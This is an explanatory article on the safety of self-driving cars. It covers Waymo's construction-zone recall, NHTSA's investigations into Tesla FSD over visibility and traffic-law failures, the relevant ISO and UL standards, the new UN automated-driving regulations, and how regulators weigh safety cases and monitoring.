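The recall report mentions no crash in any of the 13 entries, so crash statistics would have been slow to reveal either fault. Waymo found the problem by reviewing incidents. Its updated software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down is a sensible fallback because it doesn't depend on a definite detection. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the update four days later. The report contains no measurements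 of how well the update works.

### When the cameras can't see

FSD includes a component that is supposed to notice when glare, fog or dust has degraded the camera images and to warn the driver. This component checks at runtime that the cameras have a clear view of the road, which the rest of the system depends on. NHTSA investigated nine crashes in which this check may have failed, one of them fatal, and reported its findings in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either didn't detect the poor visibility or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In some additional crashes identified in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

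A warning just before impact leaves the driver no time to react. Tesla has since worked on an update to the detector. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The true number of crashes may be higher, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have caused under-reporting.

A safety filter that used the same cameras would probably have failed too. Radar might have detected the vehicle ahead, and Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. A speed limit based on visibility could also have helped. With the brakes and response time used earlier for hidden pedestrians, a car that can detect a stationary vehicle 40 metres away in fog can safely drive at up to about 21.6 metres per second, or 78 km/h. This limit is simple to prove, but the proof requires a reliable value for the detection distance.

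In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for this kind of number in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026): the greatest distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. NHTSA also asked for a description of any conditions FSD can't recognise and all materials related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The investigation had been open for more than 20 months by then, and outsiders still had no basis for calculating a safe speed.

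### Red lights and school zones

A separate federal investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns FSD breaking traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) listed 58 incidents at the time, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports involved cars running red lights or entering oncoming lanes. Some cars stopped fully at the red light and then drove into the junction.

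Temporal logic can express the rule simply as "always, if the light is red, do not enter." A filter could enforce it, with an exception for police officers, whenever the system correctly detects a red light. But some drivers complained that the car detected or displayed the wrong signal, in which case the filter would also act on the wrong signal.

Several of the incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the fault was repeatable. A car can drive millions of miles elsewhere without revealing a fault like this. Tesla has since taken action at that junction, but fixing one junction is weak evidence that the fault is gone at others with a similar layout.

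The human driver is supposed to be the safety filter in these cars. NHTSA is examining whether drivers have enough warning and time to intervene, because in some reports the car moved into an oncoming lane with little notice. Humans are poor fallback controllers when they have only a second or two to notice a mistake, understand it and take over.

In October 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reported that NHTSA was also reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, a fleet of about 1,000 vehicles, speed in school zones. NHTSA had not yet decided whether to investigate. If the allegation is accurate, the robotaxis broke one of the easiest rules to enforce, because a filter only has to compare the car's speed with the limit, although determining when the school zone is active is harder.

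### What the standards cover

Industry standards treat these failures as different kinds of problem. ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electronics and software. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but still aren't good enough, which may have been true of the cameras in the Tesla crashes.

| Standard | What it deals with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Electronic systems that malfunction | A damaged chip sends the wrong braking command |
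| ISO 21448 | Systems that work as designed but not well enough, and foreseeable misuse | Low sun hides a lorry from an undamaged camera |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components, including their training data | The training data contain too few pedestrians at night |
| UL 4600 | What a safety case for an autonomous vehicle must cover | The maker must explain how it will discover hazards that nobody predicted |

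None of these four standards requires a proof that the whole car is safe. ISO 26262 lists formal verification as one recommended method for the most critical software, but it allows others. A company can meet all four and still have a car that sometimes crashes.

The new UN rules come in two forms. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals, including EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has similar technical content and is for a wider group that includes the United States and China. It is a non-binding template that each country can choose to turn into law, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

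The UN forum voted for the rules in June 2026, but Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but a United Nations (2026) treaty notice dated 30 July gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. Both sets of rules cover Level 3 and above, so neither would apply to the supervised Teslas in the two federal investigations.

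### Why regulators accept a safety case

A maker might use a safety case to argue that its car will not run into the vehicle ahead on a motorway. It could divide the argument into four claims and support each with different evidence:

- If the gap, speeds and brakes are within stated limits, the braking rule prevents a collision. The evidence is a theorem.
- The brakes always achieve the assumed deceleration. The evidence is track tests, along with a rule that keeps the car off icy roads.
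- The sensors very rarely miss a vehicle or overestimate the gap by more than 2 metres. The evidence is labelled recordings and road data.
- The company will notice if any of this stops being true. The evidence is its monitoring of cars in service.

A regulator who accepted only proofs would have evidence for the first claim but not the other three, even though the failures described above mostly concern the third and fourth. Safety cases exist partly to make companies state and defend these assumptions. Similarly, the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require makers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk, because tests alone are not enough for such complex systems.

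Sidley notes that the UN's draft also didn't require any particular technology, so a modular car, an end-to-end policy and a hybrid can all apply for approval. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Companies could train a system to pass a fixed test, just as learned driving policies do well on familiar benchmark routes.

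But a safety case depends heavily on judgement. The car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance under which makers would explain how they apply this standard, with no method presumed better than another. Two companies could therefore choose different benchmarks and both pass. A more basic problem is that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific provision for assessing them, according to a paper the UK submitted in September 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs.

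American law makes this approach harder to adopt. Federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, as Sidley explains, and makers certify their own vehicles instead of waiting for approval. An argument that an assessor must find convincing doesn't fit that system well. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and construction zones. Meanwhile, it mostly acts through investigations and recalls, after a fault has appeared on the road.

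Monitoring can reveal some dangers before anyone crashes. The European Commission tested two simple warning signs, following distance and time to collision, on a collection of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. Such measures give results much sooner than counting deaths, but neither would detect the danger of a robotaxi driving down an empty closed lane.

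Regulators also have to decide how to handle software changes. The Netherlands has proposed assessing how a company manages its AI, including its data, testing and updates, so that authorities would not have to repeat the approval process for every new model. But Waymo's cars entered a second set of construction zones a month after the first, despite measures the company had taken in between, so an assessor would still need evidence that each important fix works.
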